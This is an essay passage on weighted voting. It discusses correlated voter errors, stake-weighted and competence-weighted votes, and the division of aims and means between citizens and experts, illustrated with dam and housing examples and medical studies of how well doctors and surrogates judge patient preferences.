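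### When people make the same mistakes

Suppose four farmers always vote as their newspaper advises, and the newspaper is right half the time. Three engineers judge independently, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. Because the farmers always agree with each other, Q estimates that they are almost always right. Because the engineers agree with the farmers only half the time, Q estimates that they are guessing. The farmers end up with all the power and the group is right half the time, although a majority vote of the engineers alone would be right 89.6 per cent of the time.

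The assumption that people judge independently is therefore much stronger than the assumption about unanimous votes. Voters share parties, newspapers, churches and friends, and agreement that comes from these shared sources counts as shared knowledge in Q.

Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs, so that people's errors are related within a bloc but not between blocs. Each bloc then gets a weight equal to the log-odds that the best decision rule within it is right. The four farmers count as a single voter who is right half the time, so they get no weight. Forty hydrologists who all rely on the same flood model would also form a bloc. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, they should have a combined weight of 1.39, rather than the 55 they would get if they were treated as independent.

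This complicates Brighouse and Fleurbaey's preference for letting experts persuade voters over giving them extra votes, because persuasion can make every voter more accurate but the majority less so. Suppose 301 farmers judge the dam independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time. Their majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If a hydrologist who is right 90 per cent of the time convinces all of them, each farmer is now right 90 per cent of the time, but so is the majority. Real farmers probably wouldn't have been independent to begin with, and the loss would be smaller if some of them checked her reasoning instead of taking her word for it.

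Related errors don't always make a majority less accurate. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, perhaps because someone has deceived or bribed him. Each of the other two is right 90 per cent of the time, but nobody knows who is who, so each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A majority of three independent voters like this would be right 64.8 per cent of the time, but here the majority is right 81 per cent of the time, because the voters' errors coincide less often.

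No set of weights gives the best rule in this case. Since one voter is always wrong, a unanimous vote must be wrong. The group should follow the majority when the vote is two to one and do the opposite when it is unanimous, which makes it right 82 per cent of the time. Shapley and Grofman also consider nine voters in three districts, each like this group of three. Taking the majority in each district and then the majority of the districts is right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.6 per cent for a simple majority of all nine voters.

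### Extra votes as a reason to study

The discussion so far has treated people's competence as fixed before the vote. In *Weighted Voting and Information Acquisition in Committees* (Takagi 2018), members can spend resources to improve it, and giving one member extra votes can help the group even if all members are equally able.

In Takagi's example, five people have a common interest in reaching the right decision. Each is right 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if she pays a cost of 0.05 to study the question. A wrong decision costs each of them 0.5. Studying is worthwhile only if a member's vote is likely enough to decide the result, so its value to her is

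0.5 × (chance that her vote decides) × (0.8 − 0.6)

| | Everyone has one vote | One member has three votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this member's vote decides | 35% | 84% |
| Value of studying to her | 0.035 | 0.084 |
| Does she study? | No | Yes |
| Chance that the group is right | 68.3% | 80.5% |

The other four don't study in either case. The member with three votes starts out no more competent than they are, but the extra votes make it worthwhile for her to study and become more competent. Once she has studied, the log-odds formula also supports giving her extra votes, since her weight should then be about 3.4 times anyone else's.

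Extra votes can also make the group less accurate than equal votes would. If studying cost 0.09, three votes wouldn't be enough to make her study, and the group would be right only 63.6 per cent of the time. Takagi finds more generally that unequal weights can be best when information is moderately costly, while equal weights are best for equally able people when information is free or too costly for anyone to acquire.

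The model's main results allow only one member to have extra votes, and they leave out how burdensome studying is for her. Takagi also suggests that giving more votes to better-educated people could discourage everyone else from learning. This would be awkward for Mill, who wanted extra votes for the educated but also wanted everyone else to have a vote because he thought voting would educate them.

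Takagi gives every member the same stake, but the formula shows what would happen if stakes differed. Suppose studying costs 0.1, and a wrong decision about the dam would cost a farmer 1 and each of the four townsmen 0.5. If a townsman has three votes, studying is worth 0.084 to him, so he doesn't study and the group is right 63.6 per cent of the time. If the farmer has them, studying is worth 0.169 to her, so she studies and the group is right 80.5 per cent of the time. Stakes can therefore be a reason to give someone extra votes even when everyone wants the same answer, because the person with the most to lose is the most likely to find out the answer. This works in a committee of five, but not in an electorate of ten thousand, where three votes would hardly ever decide the result.

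## The best weights when interests conflict

Log-odds weights leave stakes out because they are meant for cases where everybody wants the same answer. When different options are best for different people, the best choice depends on how much each person stands to gain or lose.

*Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2024) uses an example from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city proposed allowing taller buildings, which would add affordable housing but might cast shadows over existing homes. Suppose there are 100 voters. Ten are renters who could lose their homes as rents rise, and each has a stake of 100 in passing the plan. The other 90 are homeowners worried about their property values, and each has a stake of 1 in rejecting it. With one vote each, the plan loses by 90 to 10, although the renters would gain 1,000 in total and the owners would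 lose only 90. If votes count in proportion to stakes, it passes by 1,000 to 90.

### Why stake weights choose the better option

The housing result is an instance of Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem. For any two options *x* and *y*, let

d*ᵢ* = f(I*ᵢ*(x)) − f(I*ᵢ*(y))

This is their formula for person *i*'s stake, with the sign kept. She votes for *x* if d*ᵢ* is positive and for *y* if it is negative. Her weight is the absolute value of d*ᵢ*.

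The votes for *x* then add up to everything that people would gain from *x* compared with *y*. The votes for *y* add up to everything that people would lose. Subtracting one from the other gives

(votes for *x*) − (votes for *y*) = sum of all the d*ᵢ* = (social total for *x*) − (social total for *y*)

So *x* wins exactly when its social total is larger. The proof assumes that everyone votes, that everyone votes in her own interests, and that whoever sets the weights knows the stakes.

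Brighouse and Fleurbaey also use the theorem to explain some famous voting paradoxes. Suppose three households are choosing a site for a clinic, and the table shows how much each would benefit from each site.

| | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farm | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| The inn | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| The mill | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 3 | 4 |

With equal votes, North beats Middle, Middle beats South, and South beats North, each by two votes to one, so the majority never settles on a site. With stake weights, North beats Middle by 11 to 2 and South by 10 to 2, and South beats Middle by 3 to 2. Stake weights can't produce a cycle because each winning site has a higher total than the one it beats. Equal votes produced one because the inn and the mill, which cared little whether the clinic went North or South, could outvote the farm, which cared a lot.

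A closely related theorem also holds in reverse. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2017), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, credit it to Rae, Taylor and Fleurbaey. Weighted majority voting maximizes the sum of each voter's chance of getting her way multiplied by her weight, and every rule that maximizes this sum is a weighted majority rule. One person, one vote is therefore the best rule for someone who thinks it equally important that each voter gets her way. Anyone who wants equal votes on the housing plan must either think it equally important that each renter and each owner gets her way, or have a reason for equal votes other than their results.

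### What is left for the vote to settle

The weights show how much the decision matters to each person but not which side she is on, so the city still has to ask. With more than two options, there may be little left to ask. Suppose an official knows that the farm's stake is 9 between North and Middle, 1 between Middle and South, and 10 between North and South. Middle must then lie between the other two in the farm's ranking, because 9 and 1 add up to 10. The official only has to ask whether the farm's favourite is North or South to learn the whole ranking. Measuring stakes separately for each pair, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey want, therefore comes close to measuring people's preferences. Their reply to the objection that a vote would be unnecessary is strongest when there are only two options or when officials know the stakes roughly.

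Once the weights are fixed, nobody can gain by voting against the option she prefers in a choice between two. But if the city asked people to state their own stakes, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate them.

Officials don't need to know each person's exact stake, however. *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”* (Azrieli, 2015) analyses votes in which officials know only how much each person stands to gain or lose on average. If people's preferences are independent, the best rule gives each person a weight equal to her average gain when she favours a proposal plus her average loss when she opposes it.

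Azrieli's result also gives the share of the vote that a proposal should need. Suppose people who like a proposed dam gain 1 from it on average, and people who dislike it lose 5. Everyone's vote has the same weight, but the dam should pass only if more than five-sixths of them support it. This is one way to justify the large majorities that many constitutions require for some decisions.

A supermajority requirement can work badly when gains and losses are the same size. Nakada and colleagues imagine a very large electorate that needs a two-thirds majority to change anything. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of wanting a given change, the change nearly always fails, and each voter gets her way only about 40 per cent of the time. A two-thirds rule would also do nothing for the renters in the housing case, since it protects only minorities who oppose change.

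### How much equal votes can lose

Flanigan and colleagues use a quantity called distortion to measure the harm done by ignoring stakes. It is the total welfare under the best option divided by the total welfare under the winning option, in the worst case. In the housing example, the best option gives about 11 times as much total welfare as the option that wins under equal votes (1,000 divided by 90).

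A deterministic rule always picks the same winner from the same votes. Without information about stakes, there is no limit to how badly any such rule can do. If one voter prefers *a* and another prefers *b*, the rule has to choose one of them, and the voter who loses may have had a million times as much at stake.

Weighting votes by stakes can limit how much worse the outcome is than the best one. Suppose each person votes for her favourite of four options, her vote is weighted by how much she would benefit from that option, and the option with the most weight wins. The winner has at least a quarter of the total weight, so its supporters receive at least a quarter of the benefit there would be if everyone got her favourite. No option can provide more than that full benefit, so the best option provides at most four times as much as the winner. In general, the best option provides at most as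 many times the winner's benefit as there are options.

No deterministic rule can do much better if it has only one number for each voter's stake. Suppose three equally large hamlets each want a clinic of their own, and all of them rank a clinic at the crossroads second. If the crossroads would suit everyone as well as their own hamlet, choosing one hamlet's site gives only a third of the possible benefit. If the crossroads clinic would be useless to everyone, choosing it gives no benefit at all. The rankings are the same in both cases and the villagers have equal stakes, so the rule must choose the same site in both. The best choice is a hamlet, which risks losing two-thirds of the possible benefit. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method avoids this loss by measuring each villager's stake in her own hamlet's site compared with the crossroads.

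Most other common voting rules do worse. They can elect an option that is nobody's first choice, and Flanigan and colleagues prove that under such rules the possible loss is unlimited even when votes are weighted by stakes. This is a surprising argument for simply counting first choices, which many theorists consider crude. But the result concerns the worst case, and they acknowledge that the other rules may do well in typical elections. They also show that choosing the winner partly by lottery can reduce the loss to roughly the square root of the number of options.

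Mistakes in measuring stakes don't undo the benefit. If some people's stakes are overestimated relative to others' by up to some factor, the loss grows by at most that factor. In the housing case, officials could underestimate the renters' stakes by a factor of 11 and still make the right decision, because the renters would have about 91 votes to the owners' 90. If they put each renter's stake at 5 instead of 100, the plan would fail by 90 to 50. Measurement mistakes are therefore less worrying in decisions like the housing plan, where the difference in stakes is obvious, than in decisions where the two sides are close, though a mistake in a close case also does less harm.

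When officials can't estimate stakes, Flanigan and colleagues suggest giving every voter a fixed amount of voting power to spread over several decisions. Homeowners who cared more about schools than shadows would use most of theirs on schools, which would show how little they had at stake in the housing plan. The guarantee is much weaker. The limit on the loss is the square of the number of options, multiplied by a factor for how much people's total stakes differ. The renters would be at a disadvantage if they also had more at stake in schools and clinics, as the tenants did under Goodin and Tanasoca's similar rule.

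Azrieli studies how much equal votes reduce the benefit of group decisions on average, rather than in the worst case. Suppose three households have stakes of 3, 1 and 1, and each is equally likely to want either of two options, independently of the others. A household gains its stake if it gets its way and loses it otherwise. The best rule is to let the first household decide. It always gains 3, and the other two are as likely to lose as to gain, so the average total is 3. Under majority rule, each household gets its way three-quarters of the time and gains half its stake on average, so the total is 2.5. Equal votes therefore reduce the average benefit by a sixth.

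If the stakes were 2, 2 and 1, equal votes would cause no loss, because any two households would outweigh the third. If the stakes were 3, 1 and 1 but each household had a 90 per cent chance of favouring the same option, the loss would be only about 4 per cent. Azrieli proves that when everyone has the same chance of favouring an option, and gains and losses are the same size, equal votes cause a larger loss as stakes become more unequal and as the outcome of the vote becomes harder to predict. This doesn't always hold when some people are more likely than others to favour an option.

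Azrieli measures stakes by how much people would pay to get their way. He notes that ancient Rome gave richer citizens' votes more weight on the reasoning that they had more at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject money as a measure because it can favor the rich in this way, but Azrieli's mathematics would work equally well with their measure.

### When people misjudge their own interests

The theorem assumes that everyone knows which option is better for her. *What Should the Voter Know* discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of what this involves. Goldman thinks each voter's central question is which candidate would produce the better results from her own point of view. This question has a true answer, which can differ from voter to voter.

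Condorcet's jury theorem is usually about voters looking for the same truth, but it can be adapted to voters whose interests conflict. The electorate as a whole is then looking for the option that is better for most of its members, which depends on who those members are. For example, giving farmers across the border a vote might change whether a dam suits most voters, but it wouldn't change whether the dam is safe.

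Conflicting interests also make each vote less informative. Suppose 60 per cent of people would do better without the dam, and each person has a 60 per cent chance of voting for the option that is better for her. On Miller's model, only about 52 per cent will vote against the dam. With 101 voters, the option that is better for most people wins about two-thirds of the time, compared with 98 per cent if they all had the same interests. An electorate with conflicting interests would need about 2,500 voters to reach 98 per cent.

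Even if everyone answered Goldman's question correctly, the vote would show only what suits most people. In the housing example, perfectly informed voters with equal votes would reject the plan by 90 to 10. Getting the best total requires accounting for both stakes and competence.

Azrieli's result can be extended to do this, and the formula and figures that follow are original arithmetic. Suppose a person with stake *s* has probability *p* of voting for the option that is better for her. Before the vote, each option is equally likely to be the better one for her, and her interests are independent of everyone else's. If she votes for an option, it benefits her by *s* with probability *p* and costs her *s* with probability 1 − *p*. The average benefit is

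*p* × *s* − (1 − *p*) × *s* = *s*(2*p* − 1)

The rule that produces the most welfare on average adds up these amounts on each side, so her best weight is *s*(2*p* − 1). For a person with a stake of 1, the table compares this weight with the log-odds weight for cases where everyone wants the same answer.

| Chance of being right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict: 2*p* − 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
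| Everyone wants the same answer: log-odds | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

The weights in the two rows are almost proportional for people who do little better than a coin flip, but very different for excellent judges. As a person's chance of being right approaches 100 per cent, her log-odds weight grows without limit, because her vote nearly settles the question for everybody. When interests conflict, her weight never exceeds her stake, because even perfect knowledge of what suits her is no evidence of what suits anyone else.

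Now suppose each renter has a 60 per cent chance of voting for what suits her and each owner has a 90 per cent chance. With plain stake weights, the renters have 1,000 votes and the owners have 90. On average, the renters cast 600 votes for the plan and 400 against, a lead of 200, while the owners cast 81 against and 9 for, a lead of 72 the other way. The plan therefore wins on average, and would do so as long as each renter had more than a 53.6 per cent chance of voting for what suits her.

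The formula *s*(2*p* − 1) makes things worse for the renters. Each renter's weight falls to 20 and each owner's to 0.8, so the renters have 200 votes in all and the owners have 72. But the renters still make mistakes, so their votes produce an average lead of only 40 for the plan, while the owners' votes produce an average lead of 57.6 against it. So the plan now loses on average, and would win only if each renter were right more than 62 per cent of the time.

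| Rule | Weight of a renter | Weight of an owner | Chance that the plan passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 1 | 1 | Almost none |
| Stake | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| Stake × (2*p* − 1) | 20 | 0.8 | 38% |

In a city a hundred times larger, stake weights would almost always pass the plan and the combined formula would almost always reject it.

The formula does badly here because it assumes that each person's interests are independent of everyone else's, but the renters all have the same interest. Their mistakes already reduce their side's lead when the votes are counted, so reducing their weights as well penalises them twice.

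A better method for groups like these uses both kinds of weight. Within a group that shares an interest, the votes are evidence about a single question, so log-odds weights are the right way to combine them. The group's weight is then its total stake multiplied by 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the probability that its votes favour the right option. If seven renters vote for the plan and three against, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, *P* is about 84 per cent and the group's weight is 1,000 × 0.67, or about 670. If they split six to four, the weight is about 385, still far more than the owners' 90. The plan passes whenever more than half the renters support it, as it does under plain stake weights.

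Lowering the weight of people who don't know their own interests can add to the harm their lack of knowledge already does them, while informing them helps. If each renter were right 90 per cent of the time instead of 60, the plan's chance of passing under stake weights would rise from 63 to 99.8 per cent. A better-informed renter can make up for a badly informed one, but a better-informed owner can't.

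### Voters who aim at the common good

Many people don't vote only in their own interest. John Matsusaka and Chad Kendall studied California's ballot propositions from 1986 to 2020 and estimate that between 46 and 87 per cent of voters give significant weight to what a proposal would do for the common good, according to the abstract of their paper posted on Election Law Blog. The estimates depend on a model that separates public from private motives.

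Experiments suggest that self-interest also affects how people vote. *Selfish and Cooperative Voting* reports three experiments in which participants, randomly assigned to two groups, voted on policies that paid them real money. Members of the majority had to choose between the policy that was best for them and the one that was best for everyone. They were more likely to choose a policy when it paid them more. The homeowners in Cambridge also have to choose between what is best for them and what is best for everyone.

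If the homeowners all voted for the common good and judged it correctly, the housing plan would pass even with equal votes. Stake weights are most useful when a majority votes selfishly, but they also make the outcome depend heavily on the motives of the people with the most at stake. Suppose five of the ten renters vote against the plan because they want what is best for the city and wrongly believe that tall buildings would harm it. If the owners vote in their own interests, the plan fails by 590 to 500. Each of those five renters has a hundred times as much voting weight as an owner because of what the renter personally stands to lose, but they aren't using that weight to protect it.

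Wolff's mixed-motives example shows that a vote can go wrong when people vote from different motives, even if either motive alone would lead to the right result. The 40 per cent who gain from the dam vote for it selfishly. The other 60 per cent vote for the common good, but a fifth of them mistakenly think the dam serves it, so it wins with 52 per cent. It would have got 40 per cent if everyone had voted selfishly, and 20 per cent if everyone had voted for the common good and been wrong equally often. As Futility Closet quotes him, Wolff concludes that democratic voting can't be relied on to reveal either the majority's interest or the common good.

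Stake weights help in Wolff's example if the people who would lose from the dam have more at stake. If each of them would lose twice as much as each supporter would gain, the vote goes against the dam by 96 to 64. But this works only because most of the public-spirited voters happen to be right. People voting for the common good are all answering the same question, so the best weight for each vote is the voter's log-odds of answering correctly. A vote for one's own interests should count in proportion to one's stake. The ballots look identical, so an official who can't see people's motives doesn't know which weight to use.

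One response is to decide first what a vote means. *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* argues that votes in a democracy should be understood as statements about the common interest, because no account of them as expressions of preference succeeds. On this view, the renters' stakes don't justify giving them extra votes, but owners have good reason to consider what the renters would lose. The argument leaves open whether people ought to vote that way. If the owners vote for their property values, interpreting their ballots as judgements about the city's good doesn't help the renters keep their homes.

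A more practical response is to let people cast only some of their votes. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2022), in *Voting Rights, Agenda Control and Information Aggregation*, study groups such as shareholders, whose members mostly want the same thing but have unequal numbers of votes and unequal information. They show that if votes can be divided into fractions and everyone has at least one vote, the group can use all its information, however the votes are distributed. Members who know less hold back part of their votes to let better-informed members decide.

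Suppose the valley gives a farmer eight votes on the dam because of her stake, and gives an engineer one. If the only question is whether the dam is safe, and the engineer is right 90 per cent of the time and the farmer 60 per cent, their log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so the engineer should cast her whole vote and the farmer about 0.18 of a vote. If the question is instead whether to flood the farmer's fields for cheap electricity, she should cast all eight. The same distribution of votes suits both kinds of question, and no official has to decide which kind is being asked.

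This is demanding for voters, because the farmer has to know how reliable she is compared with the engineer, recognise whether their interests coincide, and trust the engineer to vote for what they both want. It also doesn't solve Wolff's problem, since a public-spirited farmer who is confident but mistaken about the common good will cast all eight votes for the wrong side.

Bouton and colleagues also find that a voting rule that uses information better can lead to worse proposals. A manager who wants a plan approved even if it is bad for shareholders may still hold it back if a defeat would embarrass her. In some cases, she holds back more bad plans under a rule that uses information less well, because shareholders are then more likely to reject whatever she proposes. This can outweigh the benefit of the better rule when her interests probably differ from the shareholders' and a defeat would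 be moderately bad for her. A company that wanted to build the dam and could choose whether to put its plan to a vote would be in a similar position.

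## Letting the affected set the aims and experts choose the means

The combined formula gives each person a single weight on the whole question, based on both her stake and her competence. Another way to use both grounds is to split the question, so that the people affected decide what the valley should aim for and experts decide how to achieve it. Christiano develops a version of this proposal in his chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (2012). Brennan calls it values-only voting and criticises it in *Values-Only Voting?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017).

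### Christiano's division of labour

Christiano thinks citizens should choose a society's "basic aims". These include what people value for its own sake, limits on what the state may do, and how much of one value to give up for another. Political parties put together packages of aims, and citizens choose between them at elections. Legislators bargain until a package has a majority. Officials and scientists then work out which policies would achieve it.

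He gives three reasons for dividing the work this way. First, people come to understand their values and interests by living their lives, but predicting the effects of a minimum wage is a full-time job. Second, whoever sets the aims is in control, provided that everyone else carries them out faithfully. Third, people lose more by having no say in their society's aims than in its scientific theories, because theories are less likely to reflect the interests of particular groups.

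*Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998) notes, in discussing Christiano's earlier work, that he wants citizens to have an equal say in the aims. This fits his view that citizens have roughly equal stakes in how a modern state is run. People's stakes in the dam differ enormously, so someone who holds the proportionality principle might accept the division of labour but weight votes on the aims by stakes.

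### A vote on aims in the valley

Suppose a dam in the valley would save 1,000 households in the town money on electricity, but might flood the land where 40 others live. The engineers have three designs, all equally safe.

| Design | Homes flooded | Town's total saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| High dam | 40 | £300,000 |
| Middle dam | 10 | £240,000 |
| Low dam | 0 | £140,000 |

If the residents ask only for cheap power and as few lost homes as possible, the engineers could defend any of the three dams. The residents also need to decide how large a yearly saving would justify flooding one home. Suppose they settle on £5,000. The engineers subtract £5,000 from each dam's yearly saving for every home it floods, which leaves £100,000 for the high dam, £190,000 for the middle one and £140,000 for the low one, so they build the middle dam. They would have built the high dam at any price below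 £2,000 and the low one at any price above £10,000. The residents don't need to understand hydrology to vote on the price, and once it is set, the engineers can apply it without knowing what a farm means to the family that lives there.

This stops the engineers from setting the price, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the residents. With equal votes, the town could choose a price of £1,000 and get the high dam. Stake weights are awkward to use here, because calculating them requires the price. Since the high dam would save each town household £300 a year, an official who gives a household on low ground thirty times the weight of one in the town has already decided that losing a home is as bad as losing £9,000 a year. But rough weights may be enough, because an official who is sure only that a home is worth more than £2,000 a year can still rule out the high dam.

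### How well doctors and relatives know what patients want

The division of labour assumes that people know their own interests better than experts do. Researchers can test this in medicine by asking patients what matters to them and asking doctors to guess the patients' answers.

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, report that doctors thought 71 per cent of breast cancer patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, while only 7 per cent of patients did. Doctors also thought 96 per cent of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59 per cent did. In a study of dementia, patients valued staying alive with severe mental decline much less than doctors expected.

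The 7 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. It appears to come from *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010), whose surveys averaged 17 patients and 21 medical staff each, and 7 per cent of 17 patients is about one woman. In *Measuring decision quality*, Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012) surveyed 440 patients and found that at least 30 per cent put keeping the breast among their top three concerns. The doctors may still have guessed too high, but probably by at most 40 points rather than 64.

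Sepucha and colleagues also found large differences between patients. On a scale from 0 to 10, women who had only the tumour removed rated the importance of keeping the breast at 6.6 on average, compared with 3.0 for women who had the whole breast removed. Some women may have adjusted their views to fit the operation they had. But if the differences existed beforehand, even a doctor who knew the average patient's priorities would misjudge many individuals.

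Relatives predict patients' treatment wishes better than doctors do, but not very well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, examined 16 studies that asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in hypothetical situations. The studies also asked the patients' surrogates, the people who would decide for them if they became incapacitated, to predict their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than relatives appointed by law, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

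Even the 68 per cent figure may overstate surrogates' accuracy. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates correctly predicted whether 192 of 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. But 195 wanted it, so always guessing "yes" would have been more accurate. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if the treatment offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. They suggest that a rule that also used details such as age and religion might do better than surrogates.

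Discussing a patient's wishes in advance doesn't reliably help surrogates predict them. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had done so predicted more accurately. But Shalowitz and colleagues found no such improvement across their studies, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that these conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know.

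All these studies treat the patient's own answer as correct, so they measure how well other people know a patient's preferences, which may differ from the patient's interests. Suppose a man says he would refuse a ventilator, but his daughter believes he would be glad of it afterwards. If she predicts that he would accept it, her prediction counts as wrong, even if she is right about what would be good for him. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, 78 per cent of surrogates in one study thought more about the patient's well-being than about the patient's preferences. Some of their wrong predictions may therefore reflect what they thought would be good for the patient rather than what they thought the patient would choose.

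The evidence supports letting the farmers say what they want instead of having engineers guess, but it gives less support to the idea that what they ask for is always best for them.

### When patients misjudge their own interests

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn cite an American study of patients with stable heart disease having a procedure to widen their arteries. Nearly 90 per cent believed that it would make a heart attack less likely, despite definitive evidence that it wouldn't. In a British trial, information about the options and an interview to clarify preferences reduced the share of women having surgery for abnormal menstrual bleeding from 48 to 38 per cent. In a Toronto trial, information about coronary heart disease reduced the share of patients who wanted surgery from 75 to 58 per cent. Mulley and Elwyn both had ties to organisations that produce such information, but the results are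 plausible.

These mistakes are compatible with the division between aims and means. The heart patients had a sensible aim, avoiding a heart attack, but were wrong about how to achieve it. If doctors had known that aim and chosen the means, the mistake need not have affected the treatment.

Errors about aims are more troubling for the proposal. A farmer who has lived on the same land all her life may have little idea how she would feel two years after moving. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn warn that patients' preferences can depend on irrational hopes and fears, or on inaccurate pictures of the future. They say a serious diagnosis is likely to change a person's priorities, so data on what matters to patients should come from people who are ill. People in the valley could likewise ask families who moved to make way for an earlier dam.

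Getting the treatment that fits one's stated aims may also matter less than expected. Sepucha and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each woman's operation from her goals. Of those who had the predicted operation, 91 per cent said they would have the same surgery again, compared with 85 per cent of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Almost everyone was satisfied, so the survey may not have been sensitive enough to detect a benefit.

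People with a lot to lose may also judge the facts in their own favour. Wishful thinking could explain some of the heart patients' mistakes, though their doctors may have explained the procedure badly. A farmer who wants to keep her home has a similar motive to believe that the dam is unsafe. The division of labour helps here because her wish to stay affects how much the valley values a home, where it is relevant, but does not affect the engineers' estimate of whether the foundation will crack.

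Experts have biases too. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn say that doctors tend to think the right treatment is the one they specialise in. In 2010, the rate at which patients with stable heart disease had their arteries widened varied nearly tenfold between areas of England. Mulley and colleagues argue that when doctors are unsure what patients want or what a treatment does, the resources available locally strongly influence them. An engineering firm that specialises in high dams might similarly recommend one for most valleys.

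### Do people with more at stake learn more?

A farmer has little reason to study the dam if ten thousand other people are voting on it, but a patient has a much better reason to study her treatment because her own choice usually decides what happens. If having a stake leads people to learn, it should lead patients to learn about their treatment.

Sepucha and colleagues gave the same quiz about breast cancer surgery to patients, medical staff and 35 healthy women. The staff got 87.7 per cent of the answers right, patients 52.7 per cent and healthy women 49.3 per cent. The difference between patients and healthy women could be due to chance. More patients than healthy women knew that removing the whole breast doesn't help women live longer than removing the tumour and having radiotherapy (57 per cent against 31). But fewer patients knew which treatment makes the cancer more likely to come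 back in the breast (46 per cent against 68).

The comparison may underestimate what the patients learned. They took the quiz about two and a half years after their diagnosis and may have forgotten a lot. The healthy women worked at one of the hospitals in the study, so they may have known more than most people. In a companion survey about chemotherapy, also called *Measuring decision quality*, patients did score 11 points higher than healthy women, but medical staff scored 31 points higher than patients.

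Patients who get good information understand their options much better. In *Can Women With Early-Stage Breast Cancer Make an Informed Decision for Mastectomy?*, Collins, Moore and colleagues (2008) studied newly diagnosed patients who had used a decision aid, which explains the benefits and risks of each treatment. Sepucha and colleagues report that 98 per cent of these patients knew that the two treatments were equally good for survival. Their average quiz score was 86 per cent, about the same as medical staff's. They still chose different treatments, and about a third had the whole breast removed.

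A large stake therefore seems to be a weak substitute for information, but people with a stake can learn quickly when someone explains the options. It is hard to say whether having cancer made these patients better learners, because there was no comparison group of healthy women who had used the same aid. For the valley, the lesson is to explain the designs to residents before they vote on the price of a home, instead of assuming that those with the most to lose will already have studied them.

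### Whether aims and means can be separated

Brennan doubts that citizens can choose sensible aims without knowing a lot about means. Parties campaign on aims such as protecting the environment or promoting growth, and a voter needs to know how much protecting the environment would slow growth before she can reasonably choose between them.

He is right that people can't settle their aims first and leave the rest to experts. In the valley, the residents couldn't have known that prices of £2,000 and £10,000 made a difference until the engineers had designed the three dams. The price also need not be the same for every home. Someone might accept £5,000 a year for each of ten scattered farms, but want far more per home if the dam would flood forty houses, a school and a chapel. That person's aims then depend on what the options turn out to be.

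Choosing means also involves choosing between values. Dam engineers decide how much to spend on reducing a tiny risk of disaster, and whether to keep the reservoir full for dry summers or leave room in it for floods. Each choice favours some residents over others. Christiano's definition partly answers this objection, because it leaves trade-offs between values to citizens. But a dam could involve hundreds of trade-offs, and citizens don't have time to vote on them all. Legislators and officials would have to make most of them by guessing what citizens would want. Doctors often misjudge what their patients want, so these guesses may be unreliable too.

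Some questions that look purely technical can be divided cleanly between experts and the people affected. When everyone wants the dam if and only if it is safe, the experts' log-odds weights depend only on their competence, while the residents can decide how sure the experts must be before the dam is built. An engineer who simply announces that the dam is "safe enough" has both judged how likely it is to be safe and decided how sure is sure enough.

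In less clear-cut cases, the way doctors and patients can decide together is a better model than a single vote on aims. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn describe three stages. The doctor first explains that there is a choice and that the best option depends on what matters to the patient. The doctor then sets out the options and watches how the patient reacts. Finally, the patient decides, or asks for a recommendation based on her priorities. In the valley, the engineers could publish their three designs, the residents could set a price, and the engineers could then look for a better design at that price. This takes much longer with a thousand households than with one patient, so it makes sense only for the trade-offs that matter most.

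Brennan also doubts that most people can think clearly about values. He points out that many students fail to grasp the basics of political philosophy in introductory courses, even though their grades depend on it. This is weak evidence that a farmer doesn't know how much her home matters to her, but it is a better reason to doubt that she knows what the valley's residents owe to people who will live there in a century. The medical evidence doesn't address that second doubt, because it concerns people's knowledge of their own priorities.

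### Checking whether the experts did as asked

Brennan compares citizens under this proposal to a yacht owner who can't sail but can tell the captain to go to Bermuda. He then argues that the comparison fails, because the owner can see whether he has reached Bermuda. If citizens elect a party that promises full employment and unemployment doubles, they can't tell whether the party failed or prevented something worse. Citizens who leave all the means to experts might also become even worse at judging them.

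The residents of the valley could check results such as how many homes the dam flooded and how much their bills fell, but they would find it much harder to check the risk of failure. Suppose they asked for a dam with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, and the engineers built one with a 1 in 100 chance. The more dangerous dam would have an 82 per cent chance of standing for twenty years, compared with 98 per cent for the dam they asked for. After twenty years without a failure, the residents would have learned very little about which one they had.

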